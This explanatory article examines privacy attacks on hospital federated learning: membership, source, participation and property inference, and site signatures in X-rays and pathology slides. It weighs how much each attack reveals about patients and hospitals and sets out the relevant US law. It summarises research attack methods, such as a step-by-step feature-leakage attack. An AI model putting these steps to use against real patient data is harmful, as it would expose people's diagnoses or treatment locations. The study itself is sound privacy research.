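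The number of hospitals someone uses can indicate something about their health, even if none of them is a specialised clinic. *Super fragmented*, a 2021 study of people with unusually many hospital stays, found that those who used one or two hospitals mostly came in with acute illness or a sudden worsening of a chronic disease. Those who used three or more were most likely to be admitted for the management of chronic illness, psychiatric disease or substance abuse.

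### A "yes" for the patient and a "no" for one record

For the man's July visit, which the general hospital set aside, the correct record-level answer is "no" even though the patient-level answer is "yes".

The answers can also differ when the hospitals did use the record. Suppose an attacker thinks there is a 10% chance that the hospitals trained on a patient's three visits, and knows that they used either all three or none. Each visit's test result multiplies the odds of membership by 3. One result raises the probability to only 25%, so the attacker would answer "no". If the three results are independent, together they multiply the odds by 27 and raise the probability to 75%. In practice, visits by the same patient resemble each other, so the combined evidence would be weaker.

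A simpler method is to classify a patient as a member if any one of their records looks like a member, but this produces more false positives for patients with many records. If a test wrongly flags 1% of non-member records, and its errors are independent, it will flag at least one of a non-member's 20 records about 18% of the time. *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* (2026), an audit of chest X-ray models, follows Knolle and colleagues in scoring each patient by their most exposed record. When the researchers reassigned membership at random, so that there was nothing to detect, about 1% of patients still had an AUC above 0.606. The audit therefore also reports each patient's average score and the score of one randomly chosen record, neither of which rises just because a patient has more records.

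Two records together can even reveal something that neither reveals alone. Liu and Li (2026), in *Cross-Silo De-Anonymization Under Local Differential Privacy*, prove this with a mathematical example that resembles a blinded drug trial. One hospital records whether a patient received bottle 1 or bottle 2, and another records which bottle contained the drug. If both were chosen at random, neither record alone shows whether the patient got the drug, but the two together do. If each hospital reports the wrong bottle 27% of the time to protect the patient, comparing the two reports still gives the right answer 61% of the time.

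## Inferring that a hospital took part and what patients it treats

An attacker who has no patient records can still try to learn about a hospital from the model it helped train. The attacker may want to know whether the hospital joined the federation, whether it contributed in a particular round, or whether its data have some property, such as many cases of a rare disease. Learning one of these doesn't necessarily reveal the others. If hospital 3 contributed in round 12, it must have joined, but knowing only that it joined doesn't reveal whether it contributed in that round. An attacker could also learn that the ten hospitals' data include many HIV patients without learning which hospital treats them.

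### Who would learn something new

| | That hospital 3 joined | That it trained in round 12 | That 40% of its patients had heart failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server | Knows already | Knows already | Can infer it from the hospital's updates |
| Another hospital | Usually knows already | Might infer it from changes in the shared model | Sees only the combined effect of all the others |
| Outsider | Might infer it if the member list is secret | Sees no separate rounds | Might infer something from the finished model |

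The server normally has to know who its clients are to work with them. *Privacy Amplification via Random Participation in Federated Learning* (2022) notes that it is difficult to hide participants' identities from the server without a trusted third party. Fellow members usually know them too, so participation inference matters mostly when the attacker is an outsider or the federation keeps its membership secret. Kerkouche, Ács and Fritz (2023), in *Client-specific Property Inference against Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning*, point out that companies in small federations may also want to hide any information about their data, including facts that aren't about any single record.

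A hospital's patient mix is different, because even the server doesn't usually know it.

### How much one hospital changes the shared model

*Towards Understanding the Influence of Individual Clients in Federated Learning* (Xue, Niu and colleagues, 2020) defines a client's influence as the difference between the model trained without it and the model trained with it. The client's latest update changes the current average, and its earlier updates changed the model from which every client started the round. In the earlier example, the smallest hospital returned 1.40 for one parameter, which raised the shared value from 0.530 to 0.539. All ten hospitals start the next round from 0.539, so some of the effect may remain even if the smallest hospital misses that round.

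A participating hospital can subtract each version of the shared model from the next. The difference is the weighted average of the changes that all the hospitals made in that round. If it suddenly points in a new direction, a new hospital may have joined, or an existing member may have added new patients.

Romandini, Mora and colleagues (2024), in *Federated Unlearning*, measured how large a trace one client can leave in a model. They trained image classifiers for 100 rounds, with and without one client, and tested them on that client's training images and on new images. The table shows the percentage of images each model classified correctly.

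| Images | Split among clients | Client's images, trained without it | Client's images, trained with it | New images, trained without it | New images, trained with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects | Even | 76.8 | 87.0 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Aircraft | Even | 66.0 | 90.0 | 68.5 | 68.8 |
| Birds | Even | 68.0 | 99.5 | 69.4 | 70.7 |
| Everyday objects | Very uneven | 67.3 | 94.6 | 70.9 | 71.0 |
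| Aircraft | Very uneven | 58.8 | 88.2 | 54.6 | 58.4 |
| Birds | Very uneven | 57.3 | 83.8 | 59.1 | 57.4 |

The trace is large, but an attacker would need the client's training images to see it this clearly. With an even split, where the new images are of the same kind as the client's own, including the client raised accuracy on its own bird images by 31.5 percentage points but on new bird images by only 1.3. Almost all of the trace came from memorised images, so an attacker without them would have noticed very little. With an uneven split, the new images represent the whole federation rather than the client, so the experiment can't show what an attacker could learn from new images of the client's kind.

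Accuracy on the client's images also jumped in the rounds it joined, so someone with those images could identify those rounds. In another simulation, with 500 clients, the client left after round 50 of 100. Its trace was still visible at the end when the data were split evenly, but disappeared within a few rounds when they were split unevenly.

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) allows a similar comparison for real hospitals and new patients, although it used central training and examined accuracy rather than privacy. The models were trained on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center. A model trained only on NIH data had an AUC of 0.695 for pneumonia in new Mount Sinai patients, and adding Mount Sinai's training data raised it to 0.805. Adding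 NIH data to a Mount Sinai model raised the AUC for new NIH patients only from 0.717 to 0.733, which is within the margin of error. An outsider with X-rays of other Mount Sinai patients might therefore have been able to detect that hospital's participation, but the NIH's participation would have been much harder to detect.

The outsider would also need to know how well the model would do without the hospital's data, because some hospitals' images are easier to classify. Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, trained one model on X-rays from Stanford Hospital. It had an average AUC of 0.816 on new Stanford images and 0.880 on images from a Spanish hospital that had no part in its training. An attacker who took the higher AUC as a sign of participation would have wrongly picked the Spanish hospital.

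### Detecting a newcomer during training

Melis, Song and colleagues (2018), in *Exploiting Unintended Feature Leakage in Collaborative Learning*, gave an early demonstration that a participant can notice when someone with unusual data joins. The participants were training a model to recognise gender in photographs, and the attacker, one of the participants, wanted to know whether photographs of a certain person were in the others' data. The attack works as follows:

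1. The attacker collects some photographs of that person and some of other people.
2. In each round, the attacker uses the shared model to compute what the updates would look like with and without the person's photographs.
3. The attacker trains a classifier to tell the two kinds of update apart.
4. The attacker subtracts its own contribution from the real change in the shared model and runs the classifier on the remainder.

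The attacker trained with one other participant for the first 250 rounds. Then a third participant joined, whose photographs all showed the person in question, and the attacker's score for that person rose from around 0 to almost 1. Melis and colleagues call these scores AUCs, but they are more likely the classifier's raw outputs, because an AUC of 0 would mean that the attacker got every comparison wrong.

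The attacker detected a property rather than a participant, because the score would probably also have risen if the existing participant had added the same photographs. To attribute the photographs to the newcomer, the attacker must know that someone joined at that point.

Melis and colleagues tested the attack in separate trials with three and five participants. In each trial, either 80% of one participant's photographs showed the target face or none did. The scores clearly distinguished these cases for two faces, but the attack failed for two others. They suggest that the attack can't work if the model doesn't internally separate the features the attacker is looking for.

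A specialised clinic is the closest medical equivalent of the newcomer, because nearly all its patients have something in common. A general hospital where 1% of patients have HIV would produce a far weaker signal.

Melis and colleagues also tested the attack on 17,938 online reviews of doctors, divided between the attacker and one other participant. The shared model predicted only the review's score, but the attacker could tell almost perfectly which specialty the reviewed doctors practised. This type of language model has a separate set of parameters for each word, and training on a batch of text changes only the sets for words in that batch. The attacker could therefore identify reviews of radiologists from words such as "mammogram". If hospitals trained a model on doctors' notes, an attacker could similarly use the names of HIV drugs to infer that a hospital treats HIV patients.

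Later researchers have tried to link such information to particular clients. *Gradient Disaggregation* (2021) uses combined updates to reconstruct which users took part in which rounds, and Kerkouche and colleagues infer facts about individual clients from sums whose contributors change between rounds. Neither approach suits a typical hospital federation, where every member contributes to every round.

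### Estimating a hospital's mix of diagnoses

A server that receives separate updates can sometimes calculate how common a diagnosis is at a hospital. Suppose the heart-failure model has one parameter, b, that raises or lowers the predicted risk for every patient. With the usual loss, a hospital's average gradient for b is

g = p − r

Here p is the average risk that the model predicts for the hospital's patients, and r is the share who developed heart failure. If the untrained model gives everyone a risk of 50% and the heart centre sends a gradient of 0.10, then r is 0.50 − 0.10, or 40%. In FedSGD, the server could therefore calculate r exactly in the first round. In later rounds, it would have to estimate p, because it doesn't have the patients' records.

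In FedAvg, the change in b also depends on how many training steps the hospital took. *Whispers of Data* (2025) points out that earlier attacks on clients' label mixes were sensitive to the size of the client's dataset and the number of local passes. Its attack estimates the dataset's size, simulates clients with similar data, and learns how their accuracy on each label changes over time. The task is easier for a hospital federation's server, which usually has each hospital's record count because it uses the counts to weight the average.

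*Fed-Listing* (2026) describes another server attack, this one on models that learn from networks of connected data points. The server uses its own data to simulate many federations with known label mixes, and trains an attack model on the last-layer gradients they produce. It then runs the attack model on the real client's gradients from every round.

These methods recover the mix of outcomes that the model predicts. To find out how many of the heart-failure patients also have HIV, the server would need an attack more like Melis and colleagues', along with example records of patients with and without HIV.

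Even a finished model may reveal something about the patient mix. In Zech and colleagues' data, 34.2% of Mount Sinai's X-rays showed pneumonia, compared with 1.2% of the NIH's. The jointly trained model had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from both hospitals together, but only 0.805 and 0.733 on the two hospitals' images separately, most likely because it had learned to give Mount Sinai's images a higher risk. An outsider could test for this by running the model on healthy patients' X-rays from both hospitals. If the predicted risk is consistently higher for one hospital, pneumonia was probably more common in that hospital's training data.

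*How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?* (2025) argues that inferring a general property of a dataset poses little privacy risk, because the property isn't specific to any one person. It makes an exception for federated learning when a client holds data on only one or a few people, such as a phone with its owner's health measurements. A hospital with thousands of patients doesn't fit that exception. Learning that 40% of the heart centre's patients develop heart failure reveals little about any one of them, although the hospital may have reasons to keep the figure secret.

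### Small federations and unusual hospitals

Averaging hides a hospital's contribution better when more hospitals take part. With three hospitals of equal size, each supplies a third of the change in the shared model, and with 30, each supplies about 3%. When Melis and colleagues had participants share gradients after every batch, their attack on face photographs had an AUC of around 0.8 with 12 participants and did worse with more. However, some people who wrote online reviews were still easy to detect with 30 participants, probably because they used unusual combinations of words.

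A small federation also makes it easier to work out whose data have the property. With only two hospitals, the answer is obvious to each of them. With ten, evidence of many child patients would still point to a particular member if only one is a children's hospital. Evidence of HIV patients would be more ambiguous, since general hospitals treat them too.

An unusual hospital may be recognisable even when its updates arrive without a name. *IntraShuffler* (2026) describes an attack on shuffled updates in which the attacker looks for pairs from different rounds that point in similar directions. Clients with unusual data tend to push the model the same way each round, so the attacker can link their updates and infer rough facts about their data. The heart centre might stand out because its updates keep raising the predicted risk.

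### Medical images that reveal their hospital

For images, an attacker may not need the model. Zech and colleagues trained a classifier to tell which of three hospital systems had taken a chest X-ray. On new patients, it was right for 99.95% of the NIH's images, 99.98% of Mount Sinai's and 95.59% of those from an Indiana network. The classifier benefited from the metal markers that technicians place in the picture to show left and right, but it didn't depend on them. When the researchers divided 100 NIH images into 49 regions each, an average of 36 regions per image were each enough to identify the NIH with at least 95% certainty.

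The classifier also separated Mount Sinai's portable X-rays by department, with no errors on 5,805 images from inpatient wards and 449 from the emergency department. The researchers later found that the departments used scanners from different manufacturers and that the emergency images had been stored with inverted colours. Rafferty and Rajan almost perfectly separated four public chest X-ray datasets, each from a different hospital or health system.

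Pathology slides have similar signatures, because laboratories stain and scan tissue differently. In *The impact of site-specific digital histology signatures on deep learning model accuracy*, Howard, Dolezal and colleagues (2021) identified which site had submitted a slide, with an average AUC between 0.964 and 0.998 depending on the cancer type. Standardising the colours reduced the AUC, but it stayed above 0.85. *Biased data, biased AI* tested a harder case, with slides from more than 140 institutions, and still identified the right institution over 86% of the time.

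General-purpose pathology models preserve these signatures in their embeddings. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen, 2025) tested ten such models on tissue from five centres. One model's embeddings predicted the centre with 99.3% accuracy but the cancer type with only 83%. A later analysis of 20 models, cited in *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), found that none was fully robust to differences between centres.

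An attacker could use such a signature to find a record's source by collecting images from the candidate hospitals, perhaps from public datasets, training a classifier on them, and running it on the target patient's scan. If the attacker already knows that the scan was in the training data, the classifier's prediction is also a prediction of which hospital contributed it, which is what source inference aims to find. Secure aggregation and differential privacy can't prevent this, because the attacker uses neither the updates nor the model. An attack on the updates would reveal something new only if it were more accurate than the classifier.

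However, the signature may identify equipment rather than a hospital. *A retrospective study of deep learning generalization across two centers* found that COVID-19 models worked across two institutions when their X-ray devices responded similarly to radiation, but not across devices that responded differently. Two hospitals with the same scanners and software might therefore be hard to tell apart. Some published tests are also easier than identifying a hospital. In *Dataset-Origin Signatures and Shortcut Learning in Screening Mammography AI*, Hajishafiezahramini, Hamilton and colleagues (2026) separated three mammography datasets almost perfectly after processing them identically, but one consisted of scanned film and the others of digital images.

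Records without images probably reveal much less about which hospital they came from. When Howard and colleagues tried to identify the site from a short table of clinical details such as age, ancestry and tumour stage, the average AUC was only 0.623. The emergency visits in the heart-failure example may reveal more than that, because they contain more laboratory values, which may vary with each hospital's equipment.

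A signature also shows where an image was made, which may not be where the federation's copy is stored. If the 71-year-old woman had her scan at a local clinic and the cancer centre later added it to its training data, the classifier would identify the clinic, but the correct source would be the cancer centre.

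## What patients stand to lose from each inference

An attacker who learns that a patient's record was in the training data, or which hospital held it, harms the patient only if that fact reveals something else, and the usual concern is a diagnosis. In some federations an attacker can infer the diagnosis from membership alone, in others only from knowing which hospital held the record, and in many from neither.

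### From membership to a diagnosis

The usual argument goes like this:

1. The hospitals trained on this person's record.
2. Everyone in the training data has a certain disease, or most of them do.
3. So this person has the disease, or probably has it.

Hu and colleagues argue that membership inference is dangerous because, if a clinical record helped to train a model associated with a disease, its owner has a high chance of having that disease. But this doesn't hold for many medical models, because a model that diagnoses a disease must also learn from people without it to tell the two groups apart. If 10% of the patients in the heart-failure data developed heart failure, membership alone implies a 10% chance, and an attacker might have guessed about the same for any emergency patient.

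Premise 2 does hold for models that predict how a disease will progress or respond to treatment, because they are trained only on people who have the disease. In *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI*, Knolle and colleagues describe a model that uses routine blood tests to predict whether immunotherapy will work against a patient's cancer. Everyone in its training data has cancer, so a successful membership attack reveals that a person has cancer, even if a layperson couldn't tell from the blood results. They add that membership may be harmless for a model trained on the general population.

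Premise 1 comes from an attack, so it is uncertain too. Putting the two premises together gives

P(disease) = m · q + (1 − m) · b

where m is the probability that the record was in the training data, q is the share of training patients with the disease, and b is the chance that this person has the disease if the record was not in the data. Suppose everyone in the data has cancer and b is 5%. An attacker who is 80% sure of membership should then put the chance of cancer at 81%. With the weaker evidence from the earlier example, where a positive test meant only a 34% chance of membership, the figure is 37%. And if q and b are equal, as they roughly are for a general-population model, the answer is b whatever the value of m. A perfect membership attack would reveal nothing about the disease.

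The harm also depends on what the attacker already knows. If an attacker knows that a patient belongs to a group in which everyone has lung cancer, learning that a hospital selected this patient for training adds nothing about the patient's health. A neighbour who knows that a man attends an oncology clinic learns little from finding him in the immunotherapy data, but an employer who has only his blood results could learn a great deal.

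### What the hospital adds

Suppose one of the ten hospitals is a cancer centre, and each hospital now holds 10,000 records. In this invented example, 90% of the cancer centre's records come from patients with cancer, compared with 5% at each of the other nine hospitals. The attacker has a record of an emergency visit that doesn't mention cancer, and knows the record was in the training data.

Across all the hospitals, 9,000 + 9 × 500 = 13,500 of the 100,000 records come from cancer patients, so an attacker who knows only that a patient's record is in the training data can infer a 13.5% chance that the patient has cancer. If the attacker also knows for certain which hospital the record came from, the chance becomes 90% for the hospital with 9,000 cancer records or 5% for any of the other nine.

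Real attacks make mistakes. If source inference names the right hospital for 67% of records (the highest rate Hu and colleagues reported for an attacker who only observes) and its errors are spread evenly over the other hospitals, it will attribute 10,000 records to the cancer centre. Of these, 6,700 belong there and 3,300 don't. Cancer patients account for 6,030 of the correctly attributed records and 165 of the others, so about 62% of the records attributed to the cancer centre come from cancer patients.

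| What the attacker knows about the record | Chance that the patient has cancer |
|---|---|
| It was in the training data | 13.5% |
| It certainly came from the cancer centre | 90% |
| It certainly came from another hospital | 5% |
| The attack names the cancer centre | 62% |
| The attack names another hospital | 8% |

The assumption about errors probably understates how much the attack would reveal. The attack tends to choose a hospital whose patients resemble the target, so cancer patients at a general hospital may be more likely than other patients there to be attributed to the cancer centre. If half of the 3,300 wrong attributions were cancer patients, the 62% would rise to 77%, because the attack would correctly indicate their cancer despite naming the wrong hospital.

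The assumption of equal sizes, by contrast, tends to overstate how much the attack reveals, because specialised clinics are often small. If the cancer centre held 1,000 of the 100,000 records and the other nine hospitals shared the rest equally, the attack would correctly attribute 670 records to the centre and wrongly attribute 3,630 others to it. For a patient whose record was attributed to the centre, the chance of cancer would rise only from 5.9% to 18%. These figures assume that the attack is equally accurate for every hospital, though a small hospital's model may overfit more and be easier to recognise.

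It is not obvious how large an increase should cause concern, but *Towards Better Attribute Inference Vulnerability Measures* (2025) suggests a rule of thumb. It uses the formula for advantage given earlier, adjusted for attacks that give an answer for only a few people. A score below 0.5 counts as safe without further review. A higher score is a reason to look more closely at how sensitive the data are and who could carry out the attack. Without the adjustment, the rise from 13.5% to 62% scores 0.56, and the rise from 5.9% to 18% scores 0.13.

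Real differences can be as large as the invented ones. For example, the pneumonia rates in the Mount Sinai and NIH chest X-rays were 34.2% and 1.2%. If the two had contributed equal numbers of images, membership alone would have implied a 17.7% chance of pneumonia. Knowing the source would have raised that to 34.2% or lowered it to 1.2%.

Membership inference and source inference tend to harm patients in different federations. If every hospital contributes only cancer patients to an immunotherapy model, learning that a patient's record was used in training reveals the cancer, and learning which hospital supplied it adds nothing to that. If ten general hospitals with similar patients train the heart-failure model, neither inference reveals much about anyone's health. Source inference matters most when a few specialised hospitals join a group of general ones.

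### Places that reveal a diagnosis

A hospital's name can also suggest where a patient was on a certain day or, since most people use a hospital near home, where the patient lives. For someone hiding from a violent partner, revealing the town could be more dangerous than revealing any diagnosis.

Attendance at a psychiatric hospital, an HIV clinic or an addiction service is sensitive whatever the record contains. *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats* (Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer, 2026) similarly argues that membership in a dataset from an addiction programme or a mental-health study can violate someone's privacy even when none of its fields is sensitive, because all its members share a confidential fact. In a mixed federation, source inference could identify the people whose records came from such a source.

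US law recognises that a facility can reveal a diagnosis. A federal regulation, 42 CFR Part 2, protects the records of people in treatment for substance use disorders. Its section *Confidentiality restrictions and safeguards* (eCFR) covers any facility, or unit of a larger hospital, that the public knows as a place only for diagnosing or treating these disorders, or for referring people to treatment. Staff there may acknowledge that an identified patient is present only with the patient's written consent or a court order. A general hospital may acknowledge a patient's presence, as long as this doesn't reveal a substance use disorder.

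When staff refuse a request for information, they may give the person asking a copy of the regulations, but may not say that the regulations restrict this particular patient's records, since that would reveal the information they are withholding.

If source inference correctly identified an addiction clinic as the source of a known person's record, it would reveal that the person was a patient there, which the clinic's staff must keep confidential. Identifying a general hospital with an addiction unit would not reveal addiction treatment unless the attack could also identify the department, as Zech and colleagues' X-ray classifier did at Mount Sinai.

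HIPAA, the main US health-privacy law, also protects information about where someone received care. HHS, the US health department, explains in its guidance that names and addresses from a phone book are not protected health information. They become protected once the list also indicates that the people on it were treated at a certain clinic, even if it includes no diagnosis.

Hospitals can share records more freely after removing identifying details. Safe Harbor, one of the two permitted methods, requires them to remove the 18 kinds of identifier listed in eCFR's *Other requirements relating to uses and disclosures of protected health information*. These include any geographic unit smaller than a state, such as a street address, city, county or ZIP code, though a hospital may keep the first three digits of a ZIP code if more than 20,000 people live in the area they cover. The list has no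 separate entry for the hospital's name, but the name usually reveals the city, so source inference could restore a detail that Safe Harbor is meant to remove.

However, the law lets hospitals share a "limited data set" that includes each patient's city or town, state and ZIP code for research, public health and health-care operations, if the recipient agrees not to identify or contact the patients. A federation could require a similar agreement from its server's operator, although this wouldn't stop someone who was willing to break it.

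These rules cover what clinics and hospitals disclose, but they do not directly address whether a hospital discloses a patient's attendance by sending an update that could reveal it. An attack also yields a probability, not confirmation from staff. The rules are good evidence that the place of treatment can be as sensitive as the diagnosis, but not that source inference breaks the law.

### Patients from a high-risk region

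Hu and colleagues illustrate the harm mainly with a group of hospitals that train a model to diagnose COVID-19. Learning that a patient's record was in the training data reveals only that the patient was tested. Hu and colleagues argue that if an attacker also learns which hospital held the record, the patient may face more discrimination, especially if the hospital is in a high-risk region or country.

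For this harm to occur, knowing the hospital must reveal the patient's region, and other people must treat the patient worse because of it. Hu and colleagues' only citation for this harm is a short letter about racism during the pandemic, which doesn't discuss the patients of particular hospitals. Studies from China, where the outbreak began in Wuhan, the capital of Hubei province, provide much better evidence on regional discrimination.

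*Stigma, Perceived Discrimination, and Mental Health during China's COVID-19 Outbreak* (Fan, Qian and Jin, 2021) reports a survey of 7,942 people in spring 2020. A random half were asked how most people would feel about someone from Hubei entering their city, and the other half were asked about someone from Sichuan, a similar province with far fewer cases. For Hubei, 59% thought most people would be unwilling to let the person in, compared with 11% for Sichuan. Hubei had few new cases by then, so fear of infection is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

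The survey also asked how often people had felt discriminated against during the Spring Festival, when cases were surging. After adjusting for age, income and other factors, Fan and colleagues found that Hubei residents had 2.1 times the odds of reporting more frequent discrimination than people with no connection to the province. For people registered in Hubei but living elsewhere, the odds were 3.1 times as high, though the survey included only 59 such people. Suspected or confirmed COVID-19 patients had 2.4 times the odds of people who had never been either. A link to Hubei therefore seems to have mattered about as much as a suspected or confirmed infection.

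He, He and colleagues (2020), in *Discrimination and Social Exclusion in the Outbreak of COVID-19*, surveyed 17,846 people in mainland China. About 51% said they would avoid people from Hubei, and 17% said they would expel them from their community. Almost 90% said they would report them to the authorities, but this is weaker evidence of prejudice, since many local governments required residents to report contact with people from Hubei. Hotels in Yunnan province turned away guests from Hubei who had already booked, whatever their state of health.

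Even a temporary link to a place could be enough to expose someone to discrimination. In *Effects of Wise Intervention on Perceived Discrimination Among College Students Returning Home*, students who had gone home from Wuhan to towns outside Hubei reported significantly more discrimination than those inside the province. The researchers suggest that people in Hubei felt they were all in the same position.

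This evidence makes the second half of Hu and colleagues' example convincing, at least for the early months of the pandemic. The first half is weaker, because the people who discriminated had easier ways to find out where someone came from. Hotels could see it on an identity card, and one family in Guangzhou told a friend that their neighbours had worked out from their car's number plate that they came from Wuhan. None of these studies examined discrimination based on someone's hospital. Source inference would matter most for someone whose link to the region was otherwise hidden, such as a traveller who had a COVID-19 test in Wuhan and then went home to another province.

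### What an attacker with the record already knows

The main objection to these scenarios is that the attacker must already have the patient's record. Hu and colleagues give their attacker the whole record, including the outcome the model predicts. An attacker with a woman's heart-failure record already knows she has heart failure, so attacking the heart-failure model can't reveal it. A full hospital record usually names the hospital too, so the attacker wouldn't need source inference to identify it.

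Jebreel and colleagues extend this to membership in general, pointing out that an attacker who knows only a few details about someone can't be sure whose record is in the training data, because other people may share those details. Only data on the whole population would rule this out, and then, as noted earlier, membership isn't secret. They also require at least 95% of an attack's positive answers to be right when 10% of the candidates are members. The test in the earlier example of 10,000 visits would fail, because only 85% would be right. After reviewing the most influential attacks on finished models, they conclude that membership inference is a weak threat under realistic conditions.

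Their argument is persuasive when someone knows only a patient's age and sex, but less so when they have a chest X-ray or a complete electrocardiogram, which will hardly ever match two people. Near-certainty is also too strict a test of harm. The hotels in Yunnan didn't wait for proof that a guest was infected, and an employer who thought there was a 62% chance that an applicant had cancer might quietly choose someone else.

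The objection still matters because the more of the record an attacker has, the better the attack works and the less there is left to learn. The most plausible victims are therefore people for whom the attacker has enough of the record to run the attack but not enough to learn the diagnosis or the hospital.

Knolle and colleagues' tests with partial emergency records and electrocardiograms, described earlier, suggest that such people exist. But the attack measures the model's confidence in the true outcome, so the attacker presumably had to know that outcome already. For the electrocardiograms, this was the heart diagnosis itself. For the emergency visits, it was whether the hospital admitted the patient, which a relative or colleague could easily know.

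The emergency visits are the better answer to the objection, though an incomplete one. They all came from one hospital's emergency department, which treats people with every kind of complaint, so finding a colleague's visit among them would reveal little to someone who already knew about the visit. Real harm would require a similar attack on a more revealing dataset. For example, an employer with a few values from a blood test might find that the test was used to train the immunotherapy model. The values would have to come from that same test or a very similar one, so results from a workplace health check two years earlier might not work.

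For source inference, the objection is harder to answer. The attacker is normally whoever runs the server, and that person would need a patient's record with the hospital's name missing. The operator could have such a record in a dataset from which patients' locations were removed under Safe Harbor. But Safe Harbor requires removing names too, so the attacker would have to identify the patient in some other way. HHS considers the risk of identification in properly de-identified data very small, though not zero. No published study seems to have tested source inference on partial records.

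An attacker who knows most of a patient's record may still not know everything sensitive about the patient. In the cancer-centre example, the attacker has the complete record of an emergency visit and still learns about a cancer that the record doesn't mention. The objection is strongest when the sensitive fact is a field in the record, and weakest when the fact depends on what the other patients in the dataset have in common.

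Confirming a secret can also harm someone when others already suspect it. If a man's brother suspects that the man attends an addiction clinic, proof could leave the man unable to deny it. Under the US rule on substance-use records, a clinic may not confirm a patient's attendance merely because it believes that the person asking "already has" the information, though the rule doesn't measure how much harm confirmation adds.

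### No documented attack on real patients

There appears to be no documented case in which someone used membership or source inference to expose a real patient. An incident database hosted by the OECD classifies Knolle and colleagues' study as an "AI incident" with realised harm, on the grounds that the attacks succeeded. The explanation in the entry, *Medical AI Models Expose Privacy Risks for Vulnerable Patients*, is AI-generated, and a notice on the page warns readers not to report its contents as the OECD's official view. The classification is hard to defend, because the researchers did not expose any patient. They were measuring the risk by attacking two public models and others they had trained themselves, all based on research datasets.

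The lack of known cases is only weak evidence of safety, because these attacks are hard to notice. Hospitals can't detect source inference by a server that only observes, and an outsider's single request for a prediction looks like ordinary use of the model. A patient who lost a job or an insurance policy because of such an attack would probably never find out why.

Criminals who want medical information have simpler options than membership or source inference. Someone who breaks into a hospital's database gets names, diagnoses and treatment dates directly, without relying on probabilities. These attacks are more likely to appeal to someone who already has legitimate access to the model or its updates and is curious about a particular person.

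Patients may also be harmed even if no attack takes place. Knolle and colleagues worry that people from minority groups, who are often more exposed to membership inference, will become less willing to contribute their data. Models would then have fewer records from these groups to learn from, and could become less accurate for them.

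## What hospitals stand to lose, and who gains from attribution

A hospital may hold facts that it wants to keep from competitors, courts or the press, and that others may have promised to keep secret. This interest is better called confidentiality than privacy, because a hospital has no diagnosis of its own to hide and so can't lose privacy in the way a patient can. A hospital can choose to give up confidentiality, and the public sometimes has good reason to override it, for instance to learn about a high death rate.

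### Rules that protect establishments

US law gives hospitals some protection of this kind. The federal Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) releases records of hospital stays, day surgery and emergency visits through its Healthcare Cost and Utilization Project (HCUP). Researchers who want the state-level data must sign AHRQ's *Data Use Agreement for HCUP State Databases* (2026), which has separate clauses for individuals and "establishments", such as hospitals. Users may not try to discover hospital names that a dataset leaves out, or publish anything that could identify a hospital "directly or by inference". Someone who worked out which hospital supplied a record would therefore break the agreement even if they identified no patient. Violations of the underlying statute can bring a civil penalty of up to $16,443.

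Hospitals get weaker protection than people do. Users may never identify a person, but some of AHRQ's datasets name hospitals, with permission from the state bodies that supply the data. Researchers may use the names for research, but not in lawsuits or for commercial or competitive purposes that affect the hospitals. AHRQ's *Data Use Agreement for HCUPnet*, which covers a public website with hospital statistics, is stricter and bans all attempts to identify establishments. These rules bind only people who use AHRQ's data, so a federation would have to write similar ones into its own contracts.

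The two kinds of protection overlap in a clinic with only one doctor, because facts about the clinic are also facts about the doctor. AHRQ includes doctors among the people users may not identify.

The ban on competitive use suggests that hospitals could lose a competitive advantage. A rival that knew how many heart patients a hospital treats might open a clinic nearby, and an insurer might use the same figure when negotiating prices. A hospital could also suffer if others learned that its data were poor, or be sued if it had used records without permission.

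There is less evidence on how much hospitals worry about this. *Federated learning enables big data for rare cancer boundary detection* (Pati, Baid and colleagues, 2022) lists privacy, data ownership and intellectual property among the concerns that make it hard to pool data. In *Federated Learning used for predicting outcomes in SARS-COV-2 patients*, Flores, Dayan and colleagues (2021) write that they believe the privacy of federated learning encouraged institutions to join their study. But both groups worked with hospitals that had agreed to join, and neither surveyed hospitals that refused.

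### A hospital with a rare condition

Chen and colleagues give an example from disease prediction. If an attacker learns that a particular hospital contributed data on a rare condition, they argue, this could expose the make-up of the hospital's patients or even the identities of individual patients. The argument has four steps, and each needs different information:

1. **The hospital took part.** The attacker needs participation inference or a published member list.
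2. **It contributed patients with the condition.** Participation is enough only if every member contributed such patients. Otherwise, the attacker can use source inference on the record of a patient who has the condition, or estimate the hospital's mix of diagnoses.
3. **Its patients have a certain make-up.** A single record gives the age and sex of one patient. The attacker needs many records from the hospital, or again an attack on its patient mix.
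4. **One of its patients is a particular person.** The attacker needs outside information, because the training data normally contain no names.

The last step also depends on how few patients the hospital has. Glioblastoma, a brain cancer, has about three new cases per 100,000 people a year, so a hospital that serves 200,000 people sees about six. Suppose an attacker has a nameless training record of a woman in her forties with glioblastoma. The attacker also knows, from a fundraising page, that hospital 3 treated a certain woman of that age for the disease. If source inference correctly traces the record to hospital 3, the chance that it is hers is

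(1 − (1 − s)ⁿ) / (n · s)

n is the number of glioblastoma patients whose records the hospital contributed, and s is the share of such patients who fit the description. The formula assumes that each patient has one record and that the hospital contributed hers. The table uses s = 10%.

| Glioblastoma patients she could be among | Chance that the record is hers |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100% |
| 2 | 95% |
| 6 (one year at this hospital) | 78% |
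| 18 (three years at this hospital) | 47% |
| 89 (the average site in Pati and colleagues' study) | 11% |
| 6,314 (all the sites in that study) | 0.2% |

The attacker is more likely right than wrong when the hospital has at most 16 patients, but reaches 95% certainty only when it has one or two. The possibility of error in source inference lowers these figures. If there is only a 67% chance that the record came from hospital 3, the 78% falls to 52%. Better outside information raises the attacker's certainty. With a description that fits only 1% of patients, the attacker would be 66% sure even for a hospital with 89 patients.

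This attacker already knew the woman's diagnosis and learns only the rest of her record. Someone who knows only that she is one of hospital 3's thousands of patients learns almost nothing about her from the fact that six of them have glioblastoma. Chen and colleagues' example is therefore convincing about the hospital's patient mix, but the attack exposes individuals only when the hospital has very few such patients and the attacker already knows a lot.

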